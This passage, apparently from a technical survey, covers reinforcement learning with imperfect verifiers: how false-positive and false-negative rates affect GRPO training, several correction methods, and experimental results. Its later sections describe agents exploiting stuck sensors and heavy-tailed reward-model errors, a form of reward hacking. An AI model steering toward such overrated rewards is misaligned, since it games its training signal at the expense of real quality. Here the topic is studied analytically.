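In this group the FPR and FNR are both 0.25, so J is 0.5, and the gap is half what it was. If all eight answers get the same mark, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

### How J enters the equation

Rad and colleagues work out the general case for large groups. Let p be the share of bad answers to a question. The average observed reward is then

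q = FPR + J(1 − p)

and the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). Subtracting q from the pass rate of each kind of answer (1 − FNR for good ones, FPR for bad ones) and dividing by σ gives their average advantages:

- good answers: Jp / σ
- bad answers: −J(1 − p) / σ

The gap between them is J/σ. Subtracting the group average removes the constant FPR that kept the corridor robot away from its dock.

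The next step is from advantages to probabilities. In the simplest version, the model chooses between one good and one bad answer, and training changes the log-odds of the bad one, log(p/(1 − p)). An update lowers the log-odds by p(1 − p) × J/σ on average, because the model learns most when both kinds of answer are common. A small change in the log-odds changes p itself by p(1 − p) times as much. With a learning rate η, the share of bad answers therefore follows

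dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

With a perfect verifier, the model improves only about a fifth as fast on a question it gets wrong 90% of the time as on one it gets wrong half the time. It never improves on a question it always gets wrong, because there is no good answer to reinforce. When there are several good and bad answers, the equation has another positive factor, which depends on how evenly the model spreads its probability among them. The most common good answer then gradually replaces the other good ones.

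Everything on the right of the equation is positive except the minus sign and possibly J, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is above 0, the share of bad answers falls towards 0.
- If J is 0, there is no average change, only random drift.
- If J is below 0, the share of bad answers rises towards 1.

As long as J is positive, errors change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". They estimate that training with a J = 0.5 verifier takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. The exact factor also depends on σ. With both error rates at 0.25, solving the equation shows that taking a question from 90% bad answers to 10% requires 2.4 times as many steps as with a perfect verifier.

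### The code-generation experiments

To test these predictions, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. They used groups of eight answers and 1,410 training steps, which covered the problems twice. They flipped the result of the unit tests at random, with an independent draw for every answer. These are the shares of 594 other problems that the model solved at its first attempt, averaged over five runs:

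| J | FPR | FNR | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | | | 12.8% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |

The direction of learning changes at J = 0, as predicted. Accuracy was still rising in the noisy runs when training stopped, so the experiments don't show that noisy and clean training reach the same end point.

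The collapse at J = −0.1 is also much faster than the equation predicts. When 87% of answers are bad, as they were at the start, the share of bad answers should rise at only about 7% of the speed at which it would fall with a perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues suggest that as the model got worse, it may have written more answers that exceeded the length limit. Those answers automatically scored 0, which would have added false negatives and lowered J further.

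At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to how quickly the last bad answers disappear, but that part of their theory suggests the opposite. After a long training time t, the share of bad answers shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if there are no false negatives, but only in proportion to 1/t if there are some.

The start of training explains the result better. When 87% of answers are bad, an FPR of 0.7 makes most of the rewards false, and σ is 0.44. An FNR of 0.7 leaves few rewards, and σ is only 0.19. Dividing by the smaller σ magnifies the remaining signal, so the equation gives 52% of the clean learning speed with false negatives alone and 23% with false positives alone. The order reverses once fewer than half the answers are bad. Training from 90% bad answers to 10% would take equally long with either verifier, so a short run on a hard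 task makes false positives look worse than a long run would.

### Does the end point stay the same?

Rad and colleagues' own theory gives one case in which it doesn't. Many developers add a *KL penalty* to keep the model close to a reference model, usually the one it started as. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty pulls the share of bad answers back towards the reference model's share, and training settles where this pull balances the push from the rewards. A smaller J weakens that push, so the model settles closer to the reference model.

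Suppose the reference model gets a question wrong half the time, and the KL penalty is set so that a perfect verifier would bring the share of bad answers down to 10%. With both error rates at 0.25, the share levels off at about 22% instead. More training won't lower it, although a weaker penalty would. Gupta and Joshi suggest this may be one reason random errors lowered final accuracy in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, whose experiments used a KL penalty.

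More computing power may not close the gap between noisy and clean training either. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. It added false positives and false negatives at controlled rates and varied the number of answers per question. Noisy training still did worse than clean training even with many more answers per question, and the benefit of adding more shrank sharply. The abstract doesn't specify whether the errors were redrawn each time or fixed for each question.

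These results are evidence against the idea that developers can compensate for a poor verifier by using larger groups. They are a less direct test of "rate, not fate", which is about very long training, because a larger group makes each update more precise but doesn't add updates.

This study also found that accuracy fell faster with false negatives than with false positives, the opposite of the result on Python problems. The equation allows for both results. False negatives slow learning more when most answers are right, which may have been the case for much of the training on GSM8K.

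### Flipping whole questions or single answers

All these calculations assume that the verifier's errors are random and independent across answers, but Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that real test suites accept the same wrong programs every time. Experiments with artificial errors differ in whether answers to the same question share an error and whether the error is redrawn when the question comes up again, and both differences affect what the experiments show.

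*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) flipped the rewards for whole questions, so that every right answer to a selected question scored 0 and every wrong answer scored 1. Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics with PPO, four answers per question and no KL penalty. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy rose from 5% to a peak of 72.02% with 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.85% without flips. At 50%, where J is 0, training failed. The main results cover 150 steps of 128 questions, or 19,200 questions from a pool of 57,000, so no question should have come up twice and it makes no difference whether errors were redrawn or fixed.

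Lv and colleagues chose to flip whole questions because they expected flips of single answers to slow learning without much effect on the final result. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found the opposite. They used GRPO on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, and the reward was the share of tests passed. They redrew the errors every time a problem came up. The table gives the final average reward on 90 other problems, measured without errors, when the flip rate was 10%:

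| What each flip affects | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No flips | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Every test of every answer in the group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, for every answer in the group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| Every test of one answer | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test of one answer | 0.852 | 0.864 |

For both models, errors that applied to the whole group did less harm. Most settings had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

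GRPO's advantage formula gives a reason to expect this order. Flipping every reward in a group reverses the sign of each advantage but leaves its size unchanged. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is (1 − f) − f = 1 − 2f = J times its clean value. Flipping single rewards also multiplies the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers by J, but it usually increases the standard deviation too, and GRPO divides by that. Suppose one answer in eight is right and f is 0.1. In a large group, the gap in average advantage between right and wrong answers is 3.02 without errors, 2.42 with whole-group flips and 2.0 with single flips.

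Unequal error rates have a different effect when errors are shared across a whole group. Suppose one random draw decides whether all the good answers in a group fail, and another decides whether all the bad ones pass. If only one of these happens, every answer gets the same reward and the group provides no training signal. If both happen, every advantage is reversed. The average advantage is still J times the clean one, but swapping the FPR and the FNR has no effect, so, as Plesner and colleagues note, such an experiment can't show whether false positives or false negatives are worse.

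They also tested higher rates of whole-group flips on Qwen3 8B, with three to six runs per setting. Averaged over two late measurements, performance fell by less than one percentage point at rates up to 20%, and by 2.0 points at 30%. At 40%, it fell substantially. The estimates are imprecise. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

This tolerance may come partly from the format penalty, which the noise never changed. An answer without a properly marked block of code always scored −0.25, so the model could learn the format however unreliable the test results were. Qwen3 8B scored only 0.487 before training, partly because many of its answers ran out of space, so some of the gain may have had little to do with better programming.

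### Some models tolerate much less

Qwen2.5-7B lost less than four points when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions. In the same experiments, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, fell to 0 on MATH-500 when they flipped the rewards for 30%. J is 0.4 at that rate, so the equation predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to Llama's weaker reasoning, and Llama also did much worse than the Qwen models without any noise.

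The choice of algorithm may have contributed. If all four answers to a flipped question are wrong, they all get a reward of 1. GRPO would ignore that group because the rewards are equal. PPO compares each reward with the critic's prediction, so it can reinforce all four wrong answers. Over many questions these updates should cancel out, but they add a lot of variance, especially for a model that is usually wrong.

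Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that tolerance of errors also depends on the task. For a chosen share of up to 2,048 training questions, they replaced the correct answer in the answer key with the model's most common wrong answer, so the errors were fixed for each question. With up to 30% of the answers wrong, accuracy in most settings stayed close to that of clean training. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% wrong. Llama models on the same subjects, and a Qwen model on graph problems, did worse once half the answers were wrong.

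Wrong answer keys affect rewards differently from random flips. Flipping 70% of rewards at random would give J = −0.4, and the model should get worse. With a wrong key, the right answer scores 0 and one particular wrong answer scores 1, but all other wrong answers still score 0. If that one answer makes up, say, 20% of the model's wrong answers, then wrong keys on 70% of questions give an FNR of 0.7 and an FPR of only 0.14, so J is still positive, at 0.16. But J is an average across questions, and on each question with a wrong key, training consistently rewards the same mistake.

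The Llama model's training rewards on mathematics were almost the same however many answer keys were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising the answers it was given. Rahman and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a further 52 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text, followed by worked solutions with explicit reasoning. This model improved during reinforcement learning with 70% of the keys wrong, which the standard instruction-tuned version had not. Tolerance of errors therefore depends on what a model has already learned as well as on the verifier.

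### Why did random rewards help some Qwen models?

A reward decided by a coin flip has an FPR and an FNR of 0.5, so J is 0 and the model should learn nothing. But in experiments by Shao and colleagues in 2025, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

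Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. Suppose an update may raise a word's probability by at most 20% of its current value. A word with a probability of 0.05 can then rise only to 0.06, while a word with a probability of 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which it can never reach. Clipping therefore limits increases for rare words but not for common ones, so even random rewards can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often solves problems by writing out code, and on this account random rewards made it do so more often, which improved its accuracy. The equation for J does not capture any such effect because it assumes very small updates, for which clipping hardly matters.

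*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete the text of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random rewards might then only help it recall memorised answers. To test this, the researchers generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model on these problems, while random rewards gave at most small and unstable gains. This is good evidence that contamination inflated the MATH-500 results, but the new problems also differ from competition mathematics, so the experiment doesn't rule out clipping as a cause.

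*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. It argues that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything. It also reports that random rewards improved models outside the Qwen family, and links these gains to the strength of the model. It describes other work that found no consistent benefit from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to how researchers measured accuracy. The studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

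Whatever the cause, a Qwen model's improvement on an old benchmark is not enough to show that the model learned anything from a noisy verifier. This affects much of the field, because 44 of the 46 model-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi recommend adding a run with random rewards, a run that rewards only the format, a second model family and test problems published after the model was trained.

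Rad and colleagues ran the first of these checks. Random rewards raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, so the gains of 1.8 to 5.8 points with noisy but informative verifiers probably came mostly from the information in the rewards. Lv and colleagues' run with 50% flips is a similar check. Training failed in that run, which shows that the result at 40% was not an effect of random rewards.

Another of their tests makes that result less impressive. They rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for using 40 words and phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "first, I need to", without checking its answers. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 5% to a peak of 70.21%, then fell as the model's answers grew too long to finish. Most of the improvement from verifier rewards therefore didn't require a verifier. Accuracy peaked 5.6 points higher with correct rewards than with the phrase reward, and only 1.8 points higher with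 rewards flipped for 40% of questions.

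## Correcting verifier errors in language-model training

Training a language model with GRPO on the surrogate reward, (observed reward − FPR) / J, gives the same advantages as training on the verifier's raw marks, even though the surrogate equals the true reward on average. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, which cancels the correction. Suppose a verifier has an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, and four of eight answers pass. The surrogates are 1.286 for a pass and −0.143 for a fail, with a mean of 0.571 and a standard deviation of 0.714. A passing answer's advantage is (1.286 − 0.571) / 0.714 = 1, the same as with the raw marks.

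Normalizing rewards within each group cancels any correction that shifts and stretches them. Subtracting the group average removes the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the stretch.

### Two ways to keep the correction

*Noise-corrected GRPO* avoids this problem in two ways. One is to train with Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant that subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The other is to divide by an estimate of the standard deviation of the true rewards.

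The verifier's mistakes make the surrogates vary more than the true rewards, so the method subtracts the extra variance:

Z = variance of the surrogates − [m × FNR(1 − FNR) + (1 − m) × FPR(1 − FPR)] / J²

Here m is the group's average surrogate, which estimates the share of good answers. The variance is the sample variance, which divides by one less than the number of answers. The method divides by √Z, and if the error rates are correct, Z on average equals the variance of the true rewards.

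For example, if three of five answers pass, the surrogates have a variance of 0.612, and the verifier's mistakes account for 0.286 of it. Z is 0.327 and √Z is 0.571. The advantage of a passing answer is 1.00, compared with 0.82 in ordinary GRPO.

Z can be negative in small groups. If a verifier rejects 39% of good answers, even a group of five good answers should get only about three passes. When four pass, m is above 1 and the formula subtracts more variance than the group has. With the error rates measured for either of the two mathematics reward models in the experiments, Z is negative whenever exactly four of five answers pass. The algorithm then replaces Z with a small positive number, which can make that group's advantages very large. A cap on the size of each gradient limits the effect on training.

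### Measuring the error rates

The full algorithm doesn't try to infer the error rates from noisy rewards. It measures them on answers whose correctness is known:

1. Set aside a fifth of the training questions, with their correct answers.
2. Spoil half of those answers, by changing numbers in mathematical solutions or adding bugs to programs.
3. Mark all of them with the reward model. The share of spoiled answers that pass is the FPR, and the share of correct answers that fail is the FNR.
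4. Train on the remaining questions, with five answers per question. Turn each mark into a surrogate and subtract the group average.
5. Divide by √Z for GRPO, or leave the result as it is for Dr. GRPO.

A *reward model* is a language model trained to score answers. The ones in these experiments give a continuous score, and the algorithm counts a positive score as a pass. The measured rates differ widely:

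| Reward model | Task | FPR | FNR | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Mathematics | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.588 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | Mathematics | 0.216 | 0.324 | 0.460 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Programming | 0.530 | 0.233 | 0.237 |

*Noise-corrected GRPO* also proves how many labelled answers are enough. To estimate J with a relative error of at most δ, with probability at least 1 − η, it is enough to have

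2 / (δ²J²) × ln(4/η)

correct answers and the same number of spoiled ones. GSM8K has 7,473 training questions, so setting aside a fifth gives about 747 answers of each kind. At 95% confidence, the error in J is then at most 0.108, which is 18.4% of J for AceMath and 23.5% for the Llama-based model.

The bound is conservative because it has to hold for any error rates. The usual standard errors for two proportions give a 95% margin of about 0.036 for AceMath and 0.045 for the Llama-based model, or 6% and 10% of J. But this calibration has a larger problem than sampling error.

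The main problem is that the FPR is measured on artificially corrupted answers rather than the language model's own mistakes. Changing a number in a correct solution often leaves a line that contradicts the next one, which a reward model may easily detect. The language model may instead misread the question and then make no errors in its calculations. AceMath's FPR during training may therefore be much higher than the measured 2%. If AceMath actually accepted 20% of the language model's wrong answers, J would be 0.408 instead of 0.588. The rate could also change as the language model learns, but the algorithm measures it only once, before training.

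### The correction only changes the scale

With one pair of error rates for all questions, the correction in Dr. GRPO simplifies to a single division. The surrogates contain the same −FPR / J for every answer, so subtracting the group average removes it:

corrected advantage = (observed reward − group average) / J

The correction now depends on the FPR and FNR only through J. It doesn't change the sign of any answer's advantage or give any question more weight relative to another. At J = 0.7, it makes every advantage 1.43 times as large, including any random error in it.

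The effect on training depends on the KL penalty, which has a coefficient β. Training with the correction maximises

(1/J) × expected advantage − β × KL

which is 1/J times

expected advantage − Jβ × KL

So correcting the rewards has the same effect as lowering the KL coefficient from β to Jβ and raising the step size by a factor of 1/J. Without a KL penalty, the correction only raises the step size.

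The theory in *Noise-corrected GRPO* shows what the weaker penalty can do. It follows a process in which every round finds the best policy under the KL penalty. The odds of a good answer (the probability of a good answer divided by that of a bad one) after a round are

odds = reference model's odds × exp(J / (βσ))

where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards before the round. Random errors make J/σ smaller than it would be with a perfect verifier, whatever the current share of good answers. The theorem concludes, in line with the analysis of the KL penalty by Rad and colleagues, that training with noisy rewards settles at a strictly lower accuracy than training with clean ones, though still above the reference model's.

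Dr. GRPO does not divide by σ, so the multiplier on the odds of a correct answer is exp(J/β). Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly half the time, and β is 0.5. A perfect verifier (J = 1) multiplies the odds by exp(2), which raises accuracy to 88%. With J = 0.5, the multiplier is exp(1), and accuracy settles at 73%. Correcting the rewards restores accuracy to 88%, as does halving β without correcting them.

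The experiments used β = 0.01. Even at J = 0.1, the lowest value tested, the multiplier is exp(10), or about 22,000. A question that the reference model gets right one time in ten would end up at 99.96% accuracy. The theorem therefore predicts almost no loss from noise at this setting, so the KL penalty's effect on the end point can't explain the large losses in the experiments.

The step size may not matter much either, because the experiments used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, so multiplying every gradient by 1.43 leaves its steps almost unchanged.

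Dividing by √Z has more effect in GRPO, because noise scales the average update by a factor that differs between questions. According to the theory, this factor is J times the ratio of the true rewards' standard deviation to that of the observed rewards. With both error rates at 0.25, it is 0.50 for a question the model gets right half the time and 0.33 for one it gets right a tenth of the time. The correction restores the weight that hard and easy questions would have had with clean rewards, but it doesn't change which answers to a question training favours on average.

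### Results with artificial errors

The first experiments flipped correct rewards at random, with known error rates. Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, two very small models, trained on GSM8K with Dr. GRPO for ten passes through the data. With clean rewards they reached 74.3% and 65.7%. These are their final accuracies with noisy rewards:

| FPR, FNR | 1/J | Qwen3-0.6B, raw | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, raw | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
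| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05, 0.15 | 1.25 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 1.43 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 2 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 3.33 | 62.2 | 68.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 10 | 48.4 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

The correction helped in every row. For Qwen, the gain grows steadily from 0.7 to 8.0 points as 1/J rises, as one would expect if the change of scale were responsible.

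The Llama results are much harder to explain. At the lowest noise level, the correction multiplies every advantage by only 1.25, yet accuracy is 10.4 points higher. At the highest, it multiplies every advantage by 10, but accuracy is only 3.6 points higher. Corrected training also beat clean training at the three lowest noise levels, even though the correction can at best reproduce the clean update with added random variation. *Noise-corrected GRPO* suggests that the correction acts as regularisation, helping the model generalise to new questions.

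Results on harder competition mathematics also varied greatly between models. At an FPR of 0.3 and an FNR of 0.4, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 52.2% to 24.9%, and the correction raised it to 31.6%. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy fell only from 52.8% to 52.6%, and the correction raised it to 53.0%. J was 0.3 for both models, so J alone doesn't predict how much accuracy a model loses.

Part of the loss occurred because the main experiments left out the usual clipping of changes in an answer's probability. In a short test of 50 training steps on Llama-3.2-1B, PPO's standard clipping raised the uncorrected scores by 5.7 to 6.8 points, and the correction added another 4.0 to 7.7. But with very tight clipping, the correction made almost no difference, and at the highest noise level it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

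### Results with real reward models

The more realistic experiments used the reward models' own marks and the error rates measured on the labelled answers. The table shows accuracies on GSM8K. In the "naive" column, GRPO received surrogates but divided by their standard deviation instead of √Z.

| Model | Algorithm | Reward model | Raw | Naive | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Dr. GRPO | AceMath | 52.5 | | 59.2 |
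| | Dr. GRPO | Llama-based | 64.0 | | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Dr. GRPO | AceMath | 70.9 | | 73.2 |
| | Dr. GRPO | Llama-based | 72.6 | | 74.9 |
| | GRPO | AceMath | 72.4 | 73.1 | 75.2 |
| | GRPO | Llama-based | 76.5 | 72.8 | 79.1 |

On APPS, a set of programming problems, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B from 9.0% to 10.5% and Llama-3.2-1B from 8.6% to 8.7%.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* shows that GRPO's division cancels the naive correction, which corrects the rewards without adjusting the variance. The runs with and without it should therefore have had identical advantages throughout, yet the result dropped from 76.5% to 72.8% with the correction. The paper treats this drop as confirmation that the naive correction does harm, but unless the code differed in some other way, the 3.7 points measure how much two runs of the same method can differ. Tiny rounding differences can grow into a gap like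 this over a long training run, even when both runs start from the same random seed.

That gap is larger than the gain from the full correction, which was 2.6 points with the Llama-based reward model and 2.8 with AceMath. All the experiments used a single seed, so none of these differences is reliable by itself.

The results are stronger taken together, because the correction came out ahead in all 22 comparisons that used Dr. GRPO for the full ten passes, which is very unlikely to be luck. Something about the larger advantages probably helps these small models. But if the equivalence holds, developers could get the same benefit without surrogate rewards by multiplying the KL coefficient by J. The experiments don't test this, and a convincing test would need several seeds.

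The experiments also don't compare the method with training directly on the questions whose answers it needs, which are a fifth of the total, or nearly 1,500 in GSM8K. An ordinary answer checker could mark those questions, and they could be used alone or mixed with the questions marked by the reward model. The checker's marks would add information about which answers are right, which rescaling does not.

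### A correction that needs only the false-negative rate

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The *backward* correction uses the surrogate reward, so it needs both error rates. The *forward* correction reweights each answer's contribution to the update and needs only the false negative rate.

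It may seem surprising that one rate is enough. Suppose every accepted answer gets a weight of FNR, and every rejected answer a weight of −(1 − FNR). The average weights are then:

- good answers: (1 − FNR) × FNR − FNR × (1 − FNR) = 0
- bad answers: FPR × FNR − (1 − FPR) × (1 − FNR) = −J

On average, good answers get a weight of zero and bad ones a negative weight, so training shifts probability from bad answers to good ones. The FPR affects only the size of this shift. The weights stay between −1 and 1 because nothing is divided by J, whereas the surrogates are −4.5 and 5.5 when both error rates are 0.45. This fits the finding of Cai and colleagues that the forward correction converges faster and stays stable under heavier noise.

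These weights are the observed reward minus a constant, 1 − FNR, so subtracting a group average would cancel the correction completely. According to Gupta and Joshi, this is why both corrections come after GRPO's normalisation. Since raw rewards already push the model in the right direction when J is positive, any advantage of the forward correction must come from the size and scatter of its updates, or from how it interacts with the normalisation.

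The FNR is also easier to measure during training than the FPR, at least for a rule-based checker that rarely accepts wrong answers. Cai and colleagues use an "appeals" mechanism, in which a small language model rechecks about 10% of the rejected answers. Suppose the checker accepts 600 of 1,000 answers and rejects 400. If the small model rechecks 40 of those 400 and finds 8 correct, about 80 of the 400 are probably correct. If all 600 accepted answers are correct too, there are about 680 correct answers in total, and the estimated FNR is 80/680, or 11.8%.

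With a sample of only 40, the true FNR could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 19%, so the estimate has to combine several batches. The small model's mistakes also affect the estimate. But unlike the calibration with spoiled answers, it uses current answers from the model being trained, and it can follow changes as training continues.

Gupta and Joshi report a test in which false negatives were made to depend on the format of the answer. The forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 for uncorrected training. With real verifiers, the gains over the rule-based reward were only 1.2 to 2.8 points, possibly because there was little to correct. On the MATH-500 problems, the rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J was about 0.9. A language model used as a verifier was much worse. It rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of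 wrong ones, so J was about 0.5.

Uncorrected noise can also damage abilities that training doesn't target. In the same experiments, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%.

Rechecking can also correct individual rewards directly. TinyV sends every answer that the rule-based checker rejects to a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, and uses the second verdict as the reward. Gupta and Joshi put its gain at 2.6 to 2.8 points, with 6% more time per training step. This gain matches the forward correction's best gain with real verifiers, though the experiments aren't directly comparable. Unlike a correction based on an estimated FNR, which treats all rejected answers the same way, TinyV can identify particular rejected answers as right.

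Both papers on correction assume that errors are random once the true reward is known. Neither tested its correction against false positives that the model could learn to trigger. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that the forward correction failed on wrong answer keys taken from a model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates.

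## Why random-noise models fail when the agent chooses the states

Even an exactly known error rate can mislead, because it is an average over the states that the agent happened to visit:

overall error rate = sum over all states of (share of visits to the state × error rate in the state)

With random errors, the FPR and FNR stay the same wherever the agent goes. When errors depend on the state, these rates change as the agent learns, because learning changes how often it visits each state. For example, a robot that learns to go to the sunlit room, where errors are more common, raises its own error rate.

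### One broken sensor among 100

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses one of 100 options. Ninety-nine give a true reward of 0.5, which their sensors always report correctly. The last gives a true reward of 0, but its sensor is stuck at 1. While the agent tries the options equally often, 1% of its readings are wrong and its average true reward is 0.495. Once it settles on the option with the highest reading, every reading is wrong and its true reward is 0. Even if it still chose at random a tenth of the time, 90.1% of its readings would be wrong.

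A sensor stuck at 0 on one of the good options would do no harm. The agent would avoid that option, the error rate it encounters would fall from 1% to 0, and the other good options would give just as much reward. Because the agent selects for high readings, it tends to choose options whose rewards are overestimated and avoid those whose rewards are underestimated.

The methods that work from the readings alone all miss the fault:

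- Averaging gives 1 for the broken option, after one reading or a million. A reward network that couldn't tell the options apart would predict 0.505 for all of them, but it would miss every real difference too.
- The majority vote and the classifier of Chen and colleagues both take 1 as the true reward, as they do in the sunlit room.
- The estimated confusion matrix records no errors, because no option has conflicting readings. The surrogate rewards therefore equal the raw ones.

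Someone who checked every option by hand would do better. They would learn that a true 0 reads as 1 and a true 0.5 reads as 0.5, so a reading of 1 should count as 0. But this works only because no option is truly worth 1. If one were, and its sensor worked, a reading of 1 could mean a true reward of either 0 or 1. The matrix rows for 0 and 1 would then be identical, so the matrix would have no inverse.

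With only two reward levels, the correction makes matters worse. Suppose each good option truly pays 1 on half of its tries and 0 on the rest, and its sensor has the corridor sensor's FPR of 0.1 and FNR of 0.2. The broken option never truly pays but always reads 1. A perfect audit of evenly spread tries would find an FPR of 0.118, an FNR of 0.2 and a J of 0.682. The average rewards are then:

| | Each good option | Broken option | Broken option's lead |
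| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Raw reading | 0.45 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Surrogate reward | 0.487 | 1.293 | 0.806 |

Dividing by J enlarges every difference between options, including the false one. A second audit after the agent had settled on the broken option would measure an FPR of 1. J would then be at most 0, and the FNR couldn't be measured because there would be no true successes.

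### Selection under random noise

Random errors also mislead an agent that picks the highest reading, but only for a while. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that if people choose the option with the highest estimated value, its true value is on average lower than the estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased.

The proof compares the chosen option with the truly best one. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high and its true value is no higher, so its error (estimate minus true value) is at least as large as the best option's. Since the best option's error averages zero, the chosen option's error averages zero or more.

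The size of the effect depends on the number of options. If they are all equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the winner is overrated on average by 0.85σ with three options and 1.54σ with ten. A formula in Ben-Haim (2019), *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives about 2.5σ for 100. If each estimate is the mean of n readings, its standard deviation is σ/√n, and the winner of 100 is overrated by

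2.5σ/√n

With σ = 0.5, that is 0.25 after 25 readings of each option and 0.025 after 2,500. The stuck sensor overstates its option by 1 no matter how many readings the agent takes.

When the options are equally good, overrating the winner costs nothing, because any choice earns the same. When they differ, the agent may pick a worse one, but more readings fix that too. Take three options whose true values are 0.1 apart, again with σ = 0.5. After 25 readings of each, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time and overrates its choice by 0.054 on average. After 225 readings of each, it picks the best one 98% of the time and overrates it by only about 0.002. (These figures use Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. The original paper understated the effect.)

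A learning agent also keeps measuring the option it has chosen. If that option looked good by luck, new readings will lower its average until another option overtakes it. But if a stuck sensor made it look good, every new reading repeats the error, so the average stays too high.

Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayesian statistics to pull the estimates towards what was expected beforehand. This corrects the overrating but doesn't help with the stuck sensor. Suppose the agent expects true values of around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 25 readings of each option with σ = 0.5, the calculation halves each estimate's distance from 0.5, so the broken option's estimate drops from 1 to 0.75. The broken option still comes first, because every distance shrinks by the same factor. After 2,500 readings, its estimate is back up to 0.995, because in the calculation, more readings mean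 less error.

### Fixed errors of different sizes

Many reward errors are fixed for each option but differ in size between options. A reward model trained on human judgements may slightly overrate many answers and greatly overrate a few. Scoring an answer again doesn't reduce its error, so the usefulness of the highest scores depends on whether they come mainly from quality or from error.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the observed reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. If V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and the same variance, the expected true reward is half the observed reward, so an answer with U = 6 has an expected true reward of 3. Selecting for higher observed rewards therefore still finds better answers on average.

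The result changes if the error X is *heavy-tailed*, meaning the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward V has a sufficiently lighter tail and is independent of X, the average true reward of answers scoring above a threshold approaches the average for all answers as the threshold rises.

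They also show that a KL penalty doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, with a probability of 1/x³ of exceeding x. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produces them once in a thousand answers, and otherwise behaves as before, gains about 1.5 points of average reward at a KL divergence of 0.013. A policy that produces scores above a million once in a million answers gains the same 1.5 points at a divergence of 0.00003. With rarer and higher scores, a policy can reach an arbitrarily large average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. It still behaves like the reference model almost all the time, so if the true reward is light-tailed, its average true reward is hardly any better than the reference model's.

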